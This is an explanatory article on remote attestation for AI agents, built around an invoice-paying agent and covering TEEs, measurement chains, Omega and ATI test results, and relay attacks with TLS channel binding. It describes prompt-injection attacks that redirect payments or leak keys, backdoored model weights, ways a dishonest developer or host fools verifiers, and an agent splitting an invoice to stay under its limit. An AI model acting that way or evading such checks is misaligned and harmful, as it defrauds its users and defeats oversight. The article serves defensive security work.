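# Runtime attestation of AI agents under attack: what it can prove and what it cannot

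## What remote attestation is, and who might attack an AI agent

Remote attestation lets a machine give a distant party signed evidence of its hardware and software state. Ordinary authentication does not provide this evidence. For example, a web server's certificate establishes the server's name, but a server that an intruder has taken over still holds its certificate. As Mihalcea (2026) explains in *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation*, a working draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), attestation lets a party take into account what the other side is running as well as who it is.

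Researchers now apply remote attestation to AI agents. Mihalcea's draft defines an agent as software, typically long-running, that uses a language model or other model to perceive, plan and act in a loop, and that calls outside tools which may read sensitive data or change the state of other systems. Agents are awkward to attest because, according to the draft, their configuration (the choice of model, the tools, the prompt template) can change while the program file stays the same, and usually changes more often than the underlying platform.

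### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a manufacturing company hands its supplier invoices to an AI agent. The agent reads the accounts mailbox, compares each invoice with the purchase orders, and sends payment orders to the company's bank. The agent's developer sells it as a service and runs it on machines rented from a cloud provider.

The agent's model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the language model turns input text into output text. Its system prompt is the standing instruction, given before every task, to pay only invoices that match a purchase order and nothing above €20,000. The harness is the program that feeds the model context, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory. The tools are the mailbox reader, the purchase-order database and the bank's payment interface. Memory holds what the agent keeps between tasks, such as each supplier's account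 number. The developer also advertises a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and can block them. The agent's credentials are a mailbox password and a key to the bank's interface.

The model often runs separately from the agent. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, ran an agent inside protected hardware but sent every model call to an outside service. Their evidence covered the program that made the calls, and they left the user to decide whether to trust the service that answered. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, designed Omega, which runs the model beside the agent on a graphics processor with its own memory protection. They also point out that one party rarely controls every part: the cloud provider hosts the environment, the model provider controls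 the model, tool providers run their own interfaces, and the application's owner supplies code and data.

When the bank asks whether this is the right agent, it is asking several questions. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the trained model, the configured agent, the running process and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. Two deployments of the same weights are the same model but may behave differently, and thousands of processes may run one configuration at once. The bank would want to know which weights, prompt and tools the agent used to produce the payment order, which process it ran in, and who authorised it to spend.

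The company has more at stake than the money in its account. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of protected hardware for agents, lists the assets at risk. The company's agent has most of them: the emails and invoices it receives, its prompt and weights, its memory and credentials, and the amount and payee in each tool call. The list also includes the attestation evidence itself, since an attacker who can falsify it may not need to attack anything else.

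### Hashes, signatures and protected hardware

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character almost certainly gives a different one, and for the functions in current use nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. A measurement is a hash of a component (code, a prompt, model weights) taken before the machine uses that component. The expected hash of a component is its reference value. A party that has the reference value for the approved harness can recognise the harness without receiving a copy of it.

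A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a particular private key signed an exact message. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which others use to check the signature. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given party or device.

These tools are not enough if the machine's own operating system signs the report. A compromised operating system that controls the processor could send a distant party the same report as an uncompromised one (Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, 2026, *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*). The signing key therefore has to be kept where the operating system cannot reach it, which in practice means in hardware.

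Most designs for agents use a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to protect code and data from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP place an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, inside a TEE. They encrypt its memory to protect it from the hypervisor, the software a cloud provider uses to run many customers' virtual machines on one computer. Intel's older SGX protects only selected parts of an application. NVIDIA's H100 extends protection to the graphics processor, where most of a large model's computation takes place.

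The TEE issues a quote, a report of software measurements signed with a private key called the attestation key. Anyone who has a copy of this key can forge quotes. The chip maker certifies a key inside the processor, which either signs the quote itself or is linked to the attestation key by further certificates. Whoever checks the quote follows this chain from the signature to the chip maker's root key, and they must already have an authentic copy of that root key.

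The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. What it includes depends on the design. Bodea and colleagues trust the processor, the graphics processor and their own runtime software, and treat the cloud provider as a potential attacker. Jin and colleagues used Nitro Enclaves, a TEE from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and trusted AWS to measure the code correctly and guard the keys. Their chain of trust ends at the cloud provider instead of a chip maker. Both systems produce a signed attestation report, but they give different assurance to a customer who fears the cloud provider.

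According to Forough and colleagues, a whole virtual machine suits a full agent service better than SGX's small compartments, but it adds more code to the TCB, all of which must be correct. They also state that attestation evidence rests on four assumptions: the hardware behaves as specified, the measured code is the code the recipient meant to trust, the cryptography holds, and the verifier checks the evidence properly.

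### One payment request and the three roles

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the IETF's vocabulary for remote attestation. It is informational and prescribes no message format. It defines three main roles. The attester produces the evidence, the verifier checks it, and the relying party acts on the result.

Say the invoice agent wants to pay a supplier €18,400, and the bank accepts orders from agents only with evidence.

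1. The agent's machine contacts the bank. The bank, as relying party, replies with a random number and asks for evidence.
2. The machine, as attester, returns a quote that contains its measurements and the random number, so that an old quote will not do.
3. The bank cannot interpret the quote and forwards it unopened to a verifier that it trusts.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the help of an endorsement, a statement in which the chip maker vouches for the device's ability to measure and sign. It then compares the measurements with the reference values, which in this case the developer supplied, and applies its own rules.
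5. The verifier sends the bank a signed attestation result. This may be a plain yes or no, or a fuller set of facts about the machine.
6. The bank applies rules of its own, and pays or refuses.

Birkholz and colleagues call this order of events the background-check model, after the way an employer calls an applicant's former employers. In their passport model, the attester first gets a signed result from the verifier, then keeps it and sends it to any relying party that requests it. Mihalcea considers the background-check model essential when evidence must be as fresh as possible, and the passport model better for speed or when the relying party cannot reach the verifier. The roles can share a machine, and a large bank might well run its own verifier.

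Within the attester, one environment collects and signs facts about another, which holds the harness. The architecture requires enough isolation between the two that the software being measured cannot forge evidence about itself.

A positive result does not oblige the bank to pay. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of an enterprise that may want only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Similarly, the developer may sell identical agents to fifty companies. These agents would all produce the same measurements, so the bank still has to establish that this one acts for this customer.

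### Three meanings of "runtime"

The phrase "runtime attestation" covers three kinds of evidence, and they answer different questions.

In one usage of "runtime attestation", the evidence describes the system's state at launch but is requested while the system runs. Jin and colleagues produce a new signed document for each user message. It covers the message and the response, but its hash of the guardrail program dates from when the program loaded. Birkholz and colleagues accept that the values in a piece of evidence may be much older than the signature over them, but the signer has to make sure that the values still hold.

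Others use the term to mean repeated measurement during execution. Thomas and colleagues combine two existing Linux tools. The Integrity Measurement Architecture hashes selected files when a process reads or executes them. The Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer re-examines the running core of the operating system for changes in its control flow and data structures, because an intruder who wants to keep access has to alter something there. Mihalcea's draft calls for fresh evidence on demand during a connection, for example when an AI agent initiates a payment. Mihalcea also notes that something may change between a check and the action that follows, however frequent the checks are.

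*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design tested in simulation, compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved values immediately before the agent runs. This check is not attestation because it runs inside one process and produces no signed report, so a distant bank would receive no evidence from it.

In the third usage, behavioural attestation, the signed evidence shows that an agent's observed actions stayed within a declared policy. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, built a system for scientific computing clusters that records the requests an agent's processes make to the operating system, such as to open a file or a network connection. The system signs these records at intervals and sends them to a central verifier, which compares them with a list of what the task permits. The idea is new, and in April 2026 *A Systematic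 Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* listed it among the gaps still to fill. Behavioural attestation is wanted because, as Otsuka and colleagues explain, the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that establishes what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

Suppose the invoice agent is examined on a Thursday afternoon. Launch evidence would show that the approved harness started on Monday. Repeated measurement would show that the harness still matched its reference value at 2:00 p.m. Evidence about actions would show that at 2:02 p.m. the agent opened a particular invoice and ordered a payment of €18,400 to a particular account.

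### Five adversaries

Published threat models classify attackers differently. Forough and colleagues distinguish an external attacker, another customer on the same cloud hardware, a malicious infrastructure operator and a compromised agent. They have no class for a developer who deceives their own users, but Jin and colleagues start from that case. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks. The invoice agent could face all of these threats, which five attacker positions cover.

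**One possible attacker is an outsider who can only write content the agent reads**, such as an email with an attached invoice. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) describes an attacker whose messages the owner lets in but whom the owner does not trust. This attacker has no physical access, no administrator rights on the host and no ally at the model provider. The attacker uses prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads to make it act for the attacker. In one of Bodea and colleagues' test cases, the user orders a transfer of 125 dollars, and the planted text tells the agent to raise the amount by 1,000 first. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) assumes that after a successful injection the attacker chooses every later tool call and its arguments. A hijacked agent is an agent in that condition whose software is genuine and whose credentials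 are valid. A hostile tool provider is in a similar position but can do more, because it can change its tool's description and answers at any time.

A **dishonest agent developer** writes the harness and prompt, selects the tools and model, and controls all of them before anyone measures them. Jin and colleagues consider a developer who claims to run a public guardrail but, through negligence or malice, skips it or runs an altered version. The invoice agent's developer might drop the check on changed bank details to speed up payments, or substitute a cheaper model for the one in the contract.

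A **malicious cloud host** may be the cloud company, one of its employees, or an intruder in its management systems. Bodea and colleagues assume it controls the hypervisor, the host's operating system and drivers, the network, the storage and the scheduler. It can read and change any memory that the hardware doesn't protect, replay or forge messages, delay the agent whenever it chooses, and switch the machine off. Another customer on the same hardware can do much less, and has to infer secrets from traces such as the timing of memory access.

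**Someone with physical access to the server**, such as a technician, a thief or the server's owner, can attach equipment to the board or the chip. The obvious target is the attestation key. Birkholz and colleagues note that possessing a device makes a number of attacks possible, and that an organisation may therefore trust machines on its own premises and refuse those that belong to others. If a verifier accepts every genuine processor of a given make, the server under attack need not be the one that runs the invoice agent.

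**The agent itself** may act outside its authority even if nobody attacks it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* includes harmful actions caused by model error, hallucination or a feedback loop, and Forough and colleagues add agents with poorly specified or unsafe goals. The invoice agent might pay the same bill twice, or split a €30,000 invoice into two payments to stay under its limit. It can use whatever its credentials allow, including the bank's payment interface.

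The table sets out what each adversary may alter, before counting any defence.

| Adversary | Prompt, harness, guardrail and model | Memory, tool calls and payments | Evidence about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who can only write content | Nothing directly | Whatever a successful injection makes the agent do | Nothing directly |
| Dishonest developer | All of the agent's own software before launch; with a remote model, the choice of service | All, through the software it writes | The reference values, where it supplies them |
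| Malicious cloud host | Stored copies before launch; anything in unprotected memory | Stored data, unencrypted traffic, the timing of each step | Can withhold, delay or replay it |
| Someone with physical access | Whatever passes through the hardware within reach | The same | Any quote, if the attack yields the attestation key |
| The agent itself | Any configuration that its credentials let it change | Its memory and every tool call it makes | Any log it has permission to write to |

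One party may hold several of these positions. A cloud company owns its buildings and usually has physical access to its servers. A developer who runs its own machines is also the host. An outsider whose prompt injection succeeds can then act with the agent's email password and banking credentials.

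## Measuring an agent's software, model, prompt and tools

A dishonest developer can leave out the guardrail before launch, and a malicious cloud host can replace a stored file. To detect either, the bank needs a record of which files the agent's machine loaded, and neither the developer nor the host should be able to rewrite it. The processor makes the first entry, and each program then has to measure the next one before starting it.

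### From power-on to a checked quote

The details differ between manufacturers. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft that engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA submitted to the IETF, lists the fields that come from an Intel TDX machine. On such a machine, the sequence for the invoice agent would be as follows.

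1. The server powers on and loads the TDX module, Intel's software for managing confidential virtual machines. The quote will include a measurement of this module and its security version number.
2. The cloud host creates the virtual machine and supplies its initial contents, normally the firmware. The TDX module hashes these contents as they enter protected memory. The host can choose what to load, but it cannot choose the resulting hash.
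3. The firmware hashes the operating system's kernel before starting it, and adds the hash to one of four registers. Software can extend these registers but cannot set them to a value of its choice.
4. The kernel, or a small program it starts, does the same for the harness, the guardrail, the tools, the system prompt and the model weights.
5. The harness requests a quote. It may include 64 bytes of its own, such as the bank's random number or a hash of some longer data.
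6. The processor reports the initial measurement, the four registers, the 64 bytes and facts about its own configuration. A signature with the attestation key turns the report into a quote.
7. The verifier checks the signature, the measurements, the random number and the configuration.

The configuration matters because a genuine quote can describe an unprotected machine. TDX has a debug mode in which the host can read the virtual machine's private memory and processor state. The quote contains a flag for this mode, but a verifier that ignores the flag would accept the machine anyway.

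TDX does not require the kernel to measure the harness, prompt or weights. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a study of how organisations manage the identities of AI systems, describes TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and a similar technology from Arm as able to attest a whole virtual machine, including the agent's runtime and weights. This holds only if those files are in the virtual machine's initial contents or if later software is set up to measure them. Otherwise, the quote covers the firmware and perhaps the kernel, and the developer could change the prompt without changing the quote.

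### One changed character in the prompt

A register has a fixed size, 48 bytes in TDX, but an agent may have hundreds of files. The machine therefore combines their hashes with this rule:

new value = H(old value || H(component))

H is the hash function, and || joins two strings end to end. The register starts at zero. Each new value depends on the one before it, so the final value depends on every component and on the order in which the machine added them.

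Suppose a toy hash function divides a number by 97 and keeps the remainder. It gives the harness the hash 41, the approved prompt 17, the tools 68 and the weights 25. If someone then changes one character of the prompt, raising the limit from €20,000 to €90,000, the prompt's hash changes to 52.

| Component added | Its hash | Register, approved prompt | Register, altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
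| None | – | 00 | 00 |
| Harness | 41 | 0041 → 41 | 0041 → 41 |
| System prompt | 17, or 52 if altered | 4117 → 43 | 4152 → 78 |
| Tools | 68 | 4368 → 03 | 7868 → 11 |
| Model weights | 25 | 0325 → 34 | 1125 → 58 |

The verifier expects 34 and receives 58, although the harness, tools and weights are the same in both cases.

With the toy function, an attacker could hide the change by using a tool file with the hash 60. Because 7860 also leaves a remainder of 3, the register would return to 03 and the final value would again be 34. A real cryptographic hash function prevents this in practice.

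The verifier cannot tell from the final value alone which component changed, so the machine usually sends a log of the individual hashes in order, and the verifier repeats the calculation. The log needs no protection of its own, because a false entry would produce a different final value. But the verifier cannot tell from the log or the register whether a change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt changes the hash as completely as raising the payment limit, so the developer has to issue a new reference value after every edit.

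### Who supplies the reference values

The value of a matching hash depends on the process that approved the component. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) proposes a hash chain over the runtime software, model weights, scoring rubric and prompt template of a system that scores grant applications. The funding agency would sign a list of the approved hashes when it adopts its policy, then enter the list in an append-only public log. This would prevent the agency from quietly changing the definition of the approved system later. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest if the agency maintains the list, and would prefer an independent body to hold it.

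The invoice agent's developer has the same conflict. If the developer computes the reference value from a harness with no guardrail, the deployed harness will match it. The bank would then not detect the missing guardrail, although it would detect if a cloud host altered the harness afterwards.

Publishing the source code helps only if others can connect it to the measured program. A reproducible build allows this because compiling the same source code with the same tools always produces exactly the same file. Many ordinary builds produce varying files because compilers may insert the date or folder names, or include files in a different order. With a reproducible build, an auditor can read the source, compile it and calculate the reference value independently, but the auditor still has to notice if the guardrail is missing or ineffective.

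A prompt needs no compiling, and if the developer wants to keep it secret, an auditor could read it in confidence and sign its hash. Model weights are harder to check because reproducing them means repeating the training run. Few outsiders have the data and computers to do that, and even those who do may get different weights because of small differences in the order of calculations.

### Adding the graphics processor

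A quote from the main processor does not by itself identify the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. A confidential GPU has its own attestation key and produces its own report. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for running AI inside protected processors and GPUs, describes the attestation procedure for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which include the H100. The GPU signs a report containing its measurements and a random number from the requester. The verifier reads the driver and GPU firmware versions from the report, downloads the matching reference files from NVIDIA, and compares the measurements against them one by one.

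A match shows that a genuine NVIDIA GPU is in confidential mode with firmware that NVIDIA recognises. It does not show which model the GPU is running, because NVIDIA's reference files cover only NVIDIA's own software. Programs on the main processor have to measure the weights before sending them to the GPU.

Two valid reports also do not prove that the processor and GPU belong to the same machine. Bodea and colleagues' system Omega addresses this by placing a hash of the GPU's report inside the processor's report, so the processor's signature covers both. This link depends on the measured software in the virtual machine, which checks the GPU and sets up an encrypted channel to it. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines, similarly adds the GPU's evidence to a combined report and treats the processor as the anchor of trust. In the documentation for its verification service,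 Intel considers joint attestation more secure than attesting the GPU alone, because the GPU relies on the processor's TEE to manage the data that passes between them.

In their draft, Kostal and colleagues include a field in the verifier's result that records whether all the parts are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". They expect a relying party to release secrets only if every part is bound and trusted. They also assume that nobody adds a GPU after the machine is set up, and that GPUs do not share confidential data directly. Larger models may need several GPUs that do share data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes such a system, with encrypted links between the GPUs, but the draft's trust model does not cover it.

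Independent researchers also know less about GPU protection than about processor protection. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reconstructs much of NVIDIA's design from experiments, because NVIDIA has published no full specification and keeps some of the software closed. The paper reports that the system encrypts most commands and data but leaves some metadata, timing and coordination signals exposed to the host. It concludes that a host could infer what the GPU is computing and, in some cases, manipulate its operations. The GPU's measurements would still match the expected values, because these weaknesses are in the approved software.

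Model owners use the same evidence to protect their weights from the machine's operator. In NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the weights stay encrypted until a key service has checked the processor and GPU and released the decryption key into protected memory. NVIDIA states that this does not remove vulnerabilities in the application.

### Omega: many agents in one confidential virtual machine

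Omega is the most detailed attempt so far to measure a whole agent, and Forough and colleagues count it among the more complete designs in the literature. Bodea and colleagues built it for AMD's SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100. It puts many agents into one confidential virtual machine rather than giving each agent its own, because such a machine took about 18 seconds to start in their tests.

This creates a new problem. By default, all the code in a confidential virtual machine has the same privileges, so a compromised agent could interfere with the others or with the software that measures it. AMD's processors offer privilege levels within the virtual machine, and the hardware enforces which level may use each page of memory. Omega's design uses three:

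- **Level 0** holds a small trusted monitor. It stores the measurements and controls what the other levels may access.
- **Level 1** holds the agent platform and an orchestrator, which starts agents, passes on their messages and enforces policy.
- **Level 2** holds the agents and the program that runs the model. Agents have separate memory, and they cannot reach the network or disk except through the platform.

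Under this design, a hijacked invoice agent could ask for a payment but could not edit the record of its own measurements or the rules in the orchestrator.

The hardware measures the monitor before the virtual machine starts. The monitor then keeps extendable registers in a virtual Trusted Platform Module, a software version of a security chip found in many computers. Omega measures the firmware and the platform, adds each result to a register, and compares it with a reference value stored in the monitor. If either comparison fails, startup stops.

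Measuring everything again for each request would be slow. On the researchers' server, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Omega therefore uses what Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation. The user checks the platform once. When an application receives its first request, Omega measures the application's code, model, policy and any adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialise a model), and keeps the hashes in protected memory. For each request, it calculates new hashes only for the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines them with the stored hashes in a signed report. This takes about 0.2 seconds. At these speeds, attestation would add almost 26 seconds to the invoice agent's first payment and about 0.2 seconds to each later one.

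This saving depends on Bodea and colleagues' assumption that a component behaves according to its measurement once Omega has validated it. They do not try to defend against a later compromise. If an attacker exploited a bug in the harness an hour after launch, the next report would contain the same harness hash as before. Besides physical attacks, their threat model excludes side-channel attacks (inferring secrets from traces such as timing) and denial of service, so it does not cover a host that delays or stops payments.

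The researchers used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to check a mathematical model of their attestation protocol. They proved that if a user successfully verifies a report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result, assuming that the hardware attestation and the connection to the component registry are sound. The proof is good evidence about the order and content of the protocol's messages, but it does not cover errors in the program that implements the protocol.

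#### The policy layer and its tests

Bodea and colleagues recognise that measurement cannot control what an agent does, so Omega also checks each message to a tool or another agent against a policy. The policy can restrict the destination, function, arguments and number of calls, and can require the user's approval. A rule for the invoice agent could allow the payment function only if the payee is on an approved list, the amount is at most €20,000, and the agent has not already paid. Omega translates these rules for Open Policy Agent, an existing policy engine, and the orchestrator runs them outside the agent's reach. If a call breaks a rule, the agent receives an error message.

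To test the policies, the team adapted MCPSecBench, a security benchmark for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They wrote their own attacks in five groups, with 20 user prompts in each, and gave the agent mock tools on three servers. In one attack, the planted text was an instruction to email the contents of a file of access keys to an outside address. In another, it was a rule that guitars must always be bought in pairs. The table gives the average of 10 runs with OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B model.

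| Attack | Success without policy | Success with policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sending private data out | 99.5% | 0% |
| Repeating a permitted action | 90% | 0% |
| Reading a forbidden file | 100% | 0% |
| Using a privileged tool | 99.5% | 0% |
| Changing the planned action | 100% | 0%, if the user rejects it |

The zeros show that the policy engine enforced the rules. They are weaker evidence that it would stop unanticipated attacks, because the researchers knew each attack when they wrote the policy against it. For changes to a planned action, such as adding 1,000 to a transfer, the defence was to ask the user, so the result holds only if the user notices the change. The researchers also left out altered tool descriptions and similar attacks, which they expect attestation to prevent.

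Blocking an attack did not always allow the agent to complete its task. GPT-OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts under normal conditions, 71.2% with the planted text, and 81% with the planted text and the policy. A smaller DeepSeek model did so for 76%, 18.3% and 27.3%. An outsider might therefore fail to redirect the company's money but still prevent many invoices from being paid.

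Omega's runtime overhead was modest. A policy check took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5% of the time a model request took. Omega completed each turn of a task 5 to 20% faster than a system with a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent. It was 7% slower than unprotected virtual machines and 36% slower than unprotected containers, a lighter form of isolation. These comparisons leave out the time spent calculating measurements.

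More importantly, the prototype did not yet have the privilege levels. The researchers also ran their evaluation without the measured start-up, and separately estimated the overhead of switching between levels. Their results support the policy engine and the speed of attestation, but do not show that the isolation withstands an attack.

### Agent Trust Infrastructure: checks in a simulation

Omega's team did not test what happens if someone replaces the agent's model or edits its prompt. Nguyen and Husain tested both cases in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*. They simulated a group of organisations whose agents exchange student records, and compared the agent's model, tools and prompt hash with approved values just before the model ran.

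The tool check covers only one web-search tool and compares only its module and function names. A version of the tool with the same names but different code would apparently pass.

Nguyen and Husain ran each attack with five wordings on five agent models, three times each, for 75 trials per attack. Errors reduced the undefended prompt trials to 67. A panel of five language models judged by majority vote whether each attack had been stopped.

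| Attack | Stopped with no defence | Stopped just before adding the check | Stopped with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replaced | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Tool replaced | 79% | 81% | 100% |
| System prompt altered | 27% | Not run separately | 100% |

The starting rates differ because language models sometimes refuse harmful requests on their own. The poisoned search tool returned an instruction to leak data, and the models usually did not comply. In the model-replacement attack, the substitute (GPT-3.5 Turbo) did the agent's normal work, so it had nothing to refuse. If the invoice agent's developer installed a cheaper model, that model would similarly have nothing to refuse.

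The improvement for tools, from 81 to 100%, could be noise. Results for attacks that the checks did not target also varied by 10 to 25 percentage points between configurations, which Nguyen and Husain treat as noise. Stronger evidence for the check is that it makes a fixed comparison and refused the altered tool in every trial.

These comparisons were unsigned and made in a simulation, and someone who controlled the host could alter both the agent and the check. The check did not measure program files, containers or the host. It ran only once, when a request entered the simulated group, and did not cover agents the request reached later. Nguyen and Husain have released a separate package in which the host signs a report of the agent's model, tools and prompt, but they did not use it for these results. A compromised host could still sign a false report.

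### What usually stays unmeasured

Even a thorough list of hashes covers only part of what determines an agent's next action.

**Memory** changes as the agent works, so it has no fixed reference value. The invoice agent keeps suppliers' account numbers there. Omega encrypts long-term memory and uses a counter to detect an old copy, which stops the cloud host from changing an account number in storage. If a fraudulent email causes the agent to save a false number, Omega will protect that number in the same way.

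**Retrieved documents** raise the same difficulty. Omega hashes a request's input, and Bicakci proposes recording the hash of each grant application. Such a hash can later show which document the agent read, but not whether the document contained hidden instructions.

**Components loaded late** do not appear in a measurement that ended at launch. The harness might download a plug-in or software library on Wednesday, two days after the quote. The register will reflect the new file only if the loading program measures it first. Otherwise the operator has to block such changes, as Kostal and colleagues require for GPUs added after set-up.

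**Remote services** run on other machines. A quote from the invoice agent's server may cover the code that calls the purchase-order database, but it doesn't cover the database's software or show that its answers are true. If the model itself is remote, the bank needs other evidence of which model it is.

### Backdoors and the hash of the weights

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker has trained into a model and that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The invoice model might match invoices to orders correctly but approve any invoice with a certain phrase in the footer. The attacker could be the model's supplier or someone who slipped examples into the training data.

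The backdoor is in the weights before anyone hashes them. The hash function processes the weights as a string of bytes and does not test how the model responds to inputs. If the developer approves the file, the backdoored model's hash becomes the reference value, and every later quote will match it. The bank also has no clean copy for comparison, because this version of the model may never have existed without the backdoor.

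Bodea and colleagues list model attestation as their defence against a "model backdoor". Attestation can detect that someone has replaced an approved model with a backdoored one, because the hash changes, but it cannot detect a backdoor that was already in the approved model. Bicakci makes a similar point about biases acquired in training, which every deployment of a model inherits, however securely the operator attests it.

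A bank could commission tests of the model before accepting its hash. The bank could then use the hash to confirm that the agent is running the weights the testers examined. However, the testers would probably miss the backdoor unless one of their test invoices contained the trigger phrase.

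## Tying the evidence to one session and one response

Suppose an independent auditor has read the invoice agent's harness, found the guardrail in it and published the reference values. A quote that matches them shows that a genuine processor measured this software at some point. It does not show that the quote is recent, that it came from the machine the bank is connected to, or that the measured program wrote the payment order. A dishonest developer could exploit any of these gaps with a genuine quote, without compromising the attestation key.

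### Old quotes and fresh numbers

The simplest deception is to replay an old quote. The developer runs the approved agent on Monday, saves its quote, and on Tuesday switches to a version that no longer checks changes to bank details. If the bank accepts any valid quote, the developer can keep sending the one from Monday.

The random number in the bank's request, usually called a nonce, prevents this. A nonce of 32 random bytes has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so a saved quote will practically never contain the right one. The bank also has to remember which nonces it has issued and accept each only once.

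A correct nonce shows only that the signature is recent, and the measurements may be much older. *SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker can exploit this in Intel's SGX, whose quotes describe a protected compartment, or enclave, as it was when it started. In the paper's example, a customer wants to run a Python application in the cloud and will send it secrets after attestation succeeds. The attacker starts the genuine Python interpreter in an enclave but configures it to load a malicious library. The interpreter's measurement is still correct because it does not include the configuration. The library then answers the customer's challenge, including the nonce, and receives the secrets.

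Gregor and colleagues address this by making each enclave a singleton, which an attacker cannot reuse for another purpose, and by including the supplied secrets and the file system in the attestation. This slowed real applications by 1 to 13%. The invoice agent's harness resembles the Python interpreter because the prompt and plug-ins it loads determine much of what it does.

### A relay attempt

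A nonce does not stop a relay attack, in which an attacker presents a genuine quote from one machine as if it described another. Suppose the developer rents two machines. The approved machine runs the agent that the auditor examined, while the altered machine runs the version without the check on bank details. The altered machine contacts the bank.

1. The bank sends the altered machine the nonce 31.
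2. The altered machine connects to the approved machine, poses as a bank, and passes on the nonce.
3. The approved machine returns a genuine quote that contains 31.
4. The altered machine forwards this quote to the bank, followed by its own payment order.

The signature is valid, the measurements match and the nonce is correct, so the bank pays. Sardar (2026) presented the same attack, with an adversary between a genuine AI agent and the relying party, at an IETF meeting in July.

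The remedy is channel binding, which means putting something in the quote that belongs to one encrypted connection. Most such connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS). In the opening exchange, called the handshake, an end that wants to prove its identity sends a public key and signs with the matching private key. The approved agent can therefore combine the nonce with the public key it is using on that connection:

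report data = H(nonce || public key)

This example uses the toy hash function that keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The approved machine's public key is 08, and the altered machine's is 77. In step 3, the approved machine would put H(3108) = 4 in its quote. The bank sees the key 77 on its own connection, so it expects H(3177) = 73 and refuses the payment.

The altered machine cannot present 08 as its own key, because it lacks the private key needed to complete the handshake. It also cannot get the approved agent to sign for 77, because that agent's measured code always inserts its own key. It could request a quote with the value 73 from its own processor, but that quote would contain the altered agent's measurements. It could pass the bank's encrypted traffic to the approved machine without decrypting it, but the bank would then be dealing with the approved agent.

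### Which key to put in the quote

This check works only if the private key never leaves the approved machine. In TLS 1.3, the current version, a server often uses the same signing key for many connections, but each connection also has its own key shares. The client picks a secret x and sends gˣ, the server picks a secret y and sends gʸ, and both can calculate gˣʸ, from which they derive the encryption keys. An eavesdropper who sees only gˣ and gʸ has no practical way to calculate gˣʸ.

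*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who reads a customer's requests by intercepting and copying them. The attacker forwards each request to the genuine service and returns the genuine answer, so the customer notices nothing. Such an attacker could copy the manufacturing company's invoices and emails while every payment went through correctly.

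Gu and colleagues identify two sets of resources, either of which would be enough for an attacker. The first is the service's signing key and access to a live protected machine that the customer's rules accept, which the attacker can use together to obtain the request. The second is the signing key and a copy of whichever private key the evidence vouches for, which let the attacker use an ordinary computer instead. Several existing designs use one key for both purposes, so an attacker who steals it needs nothing else.

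TLSLatch attests the server's key share for the current connection. A thief with the signing key could still start a new connection, but the genuine machine's evidence would not cover the thief's key share. TLSLatch also holds back the client's outgoing data until verification succeeds. On a server with Hygon's confidential virtual machines, it completed small requests in 57 to 66% less time than a gateway that wraps one TLS connection inside another. The analysis of TLSLatch assumes that nobody can forge an attestation quote, which physical attacks call into question.

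The first set of resources remains a problem even with a separate key share for each connection. An attacker might divert the customer to a different machine that runs approved software but is in a building where the attacker can tamper with it. Mihalcea's draft therefore specifies evidence that includes the identifier the infrastructure provider assigned to the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proof that the machine belongs to an organisation whose premises are secure enough to rule out physical attacks.

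### The IETF drafts and the formal analysis of relays

The IETF's SEAT working group addresses this problem. Its charter, on the *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page, calls for a standard that ties evidence to one TLS 1.3 connection and allows fresh evidence for each connection. The standard may add extensions but may not change TLS's existing messages or the way it derives keys. The group also has to involve researchers in formal analysis while it writes the specification.

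The work is at an early stage. According to the IETF's list of its documents, the group has adopted only the draft on security goals that Mihalcea began, in a version dated 15 September 2026. The protocol proposals are still individual drafts. Mihalcea asks for attestation to supplement certificates rather than replace them, so that an attacker would have to defeat both.

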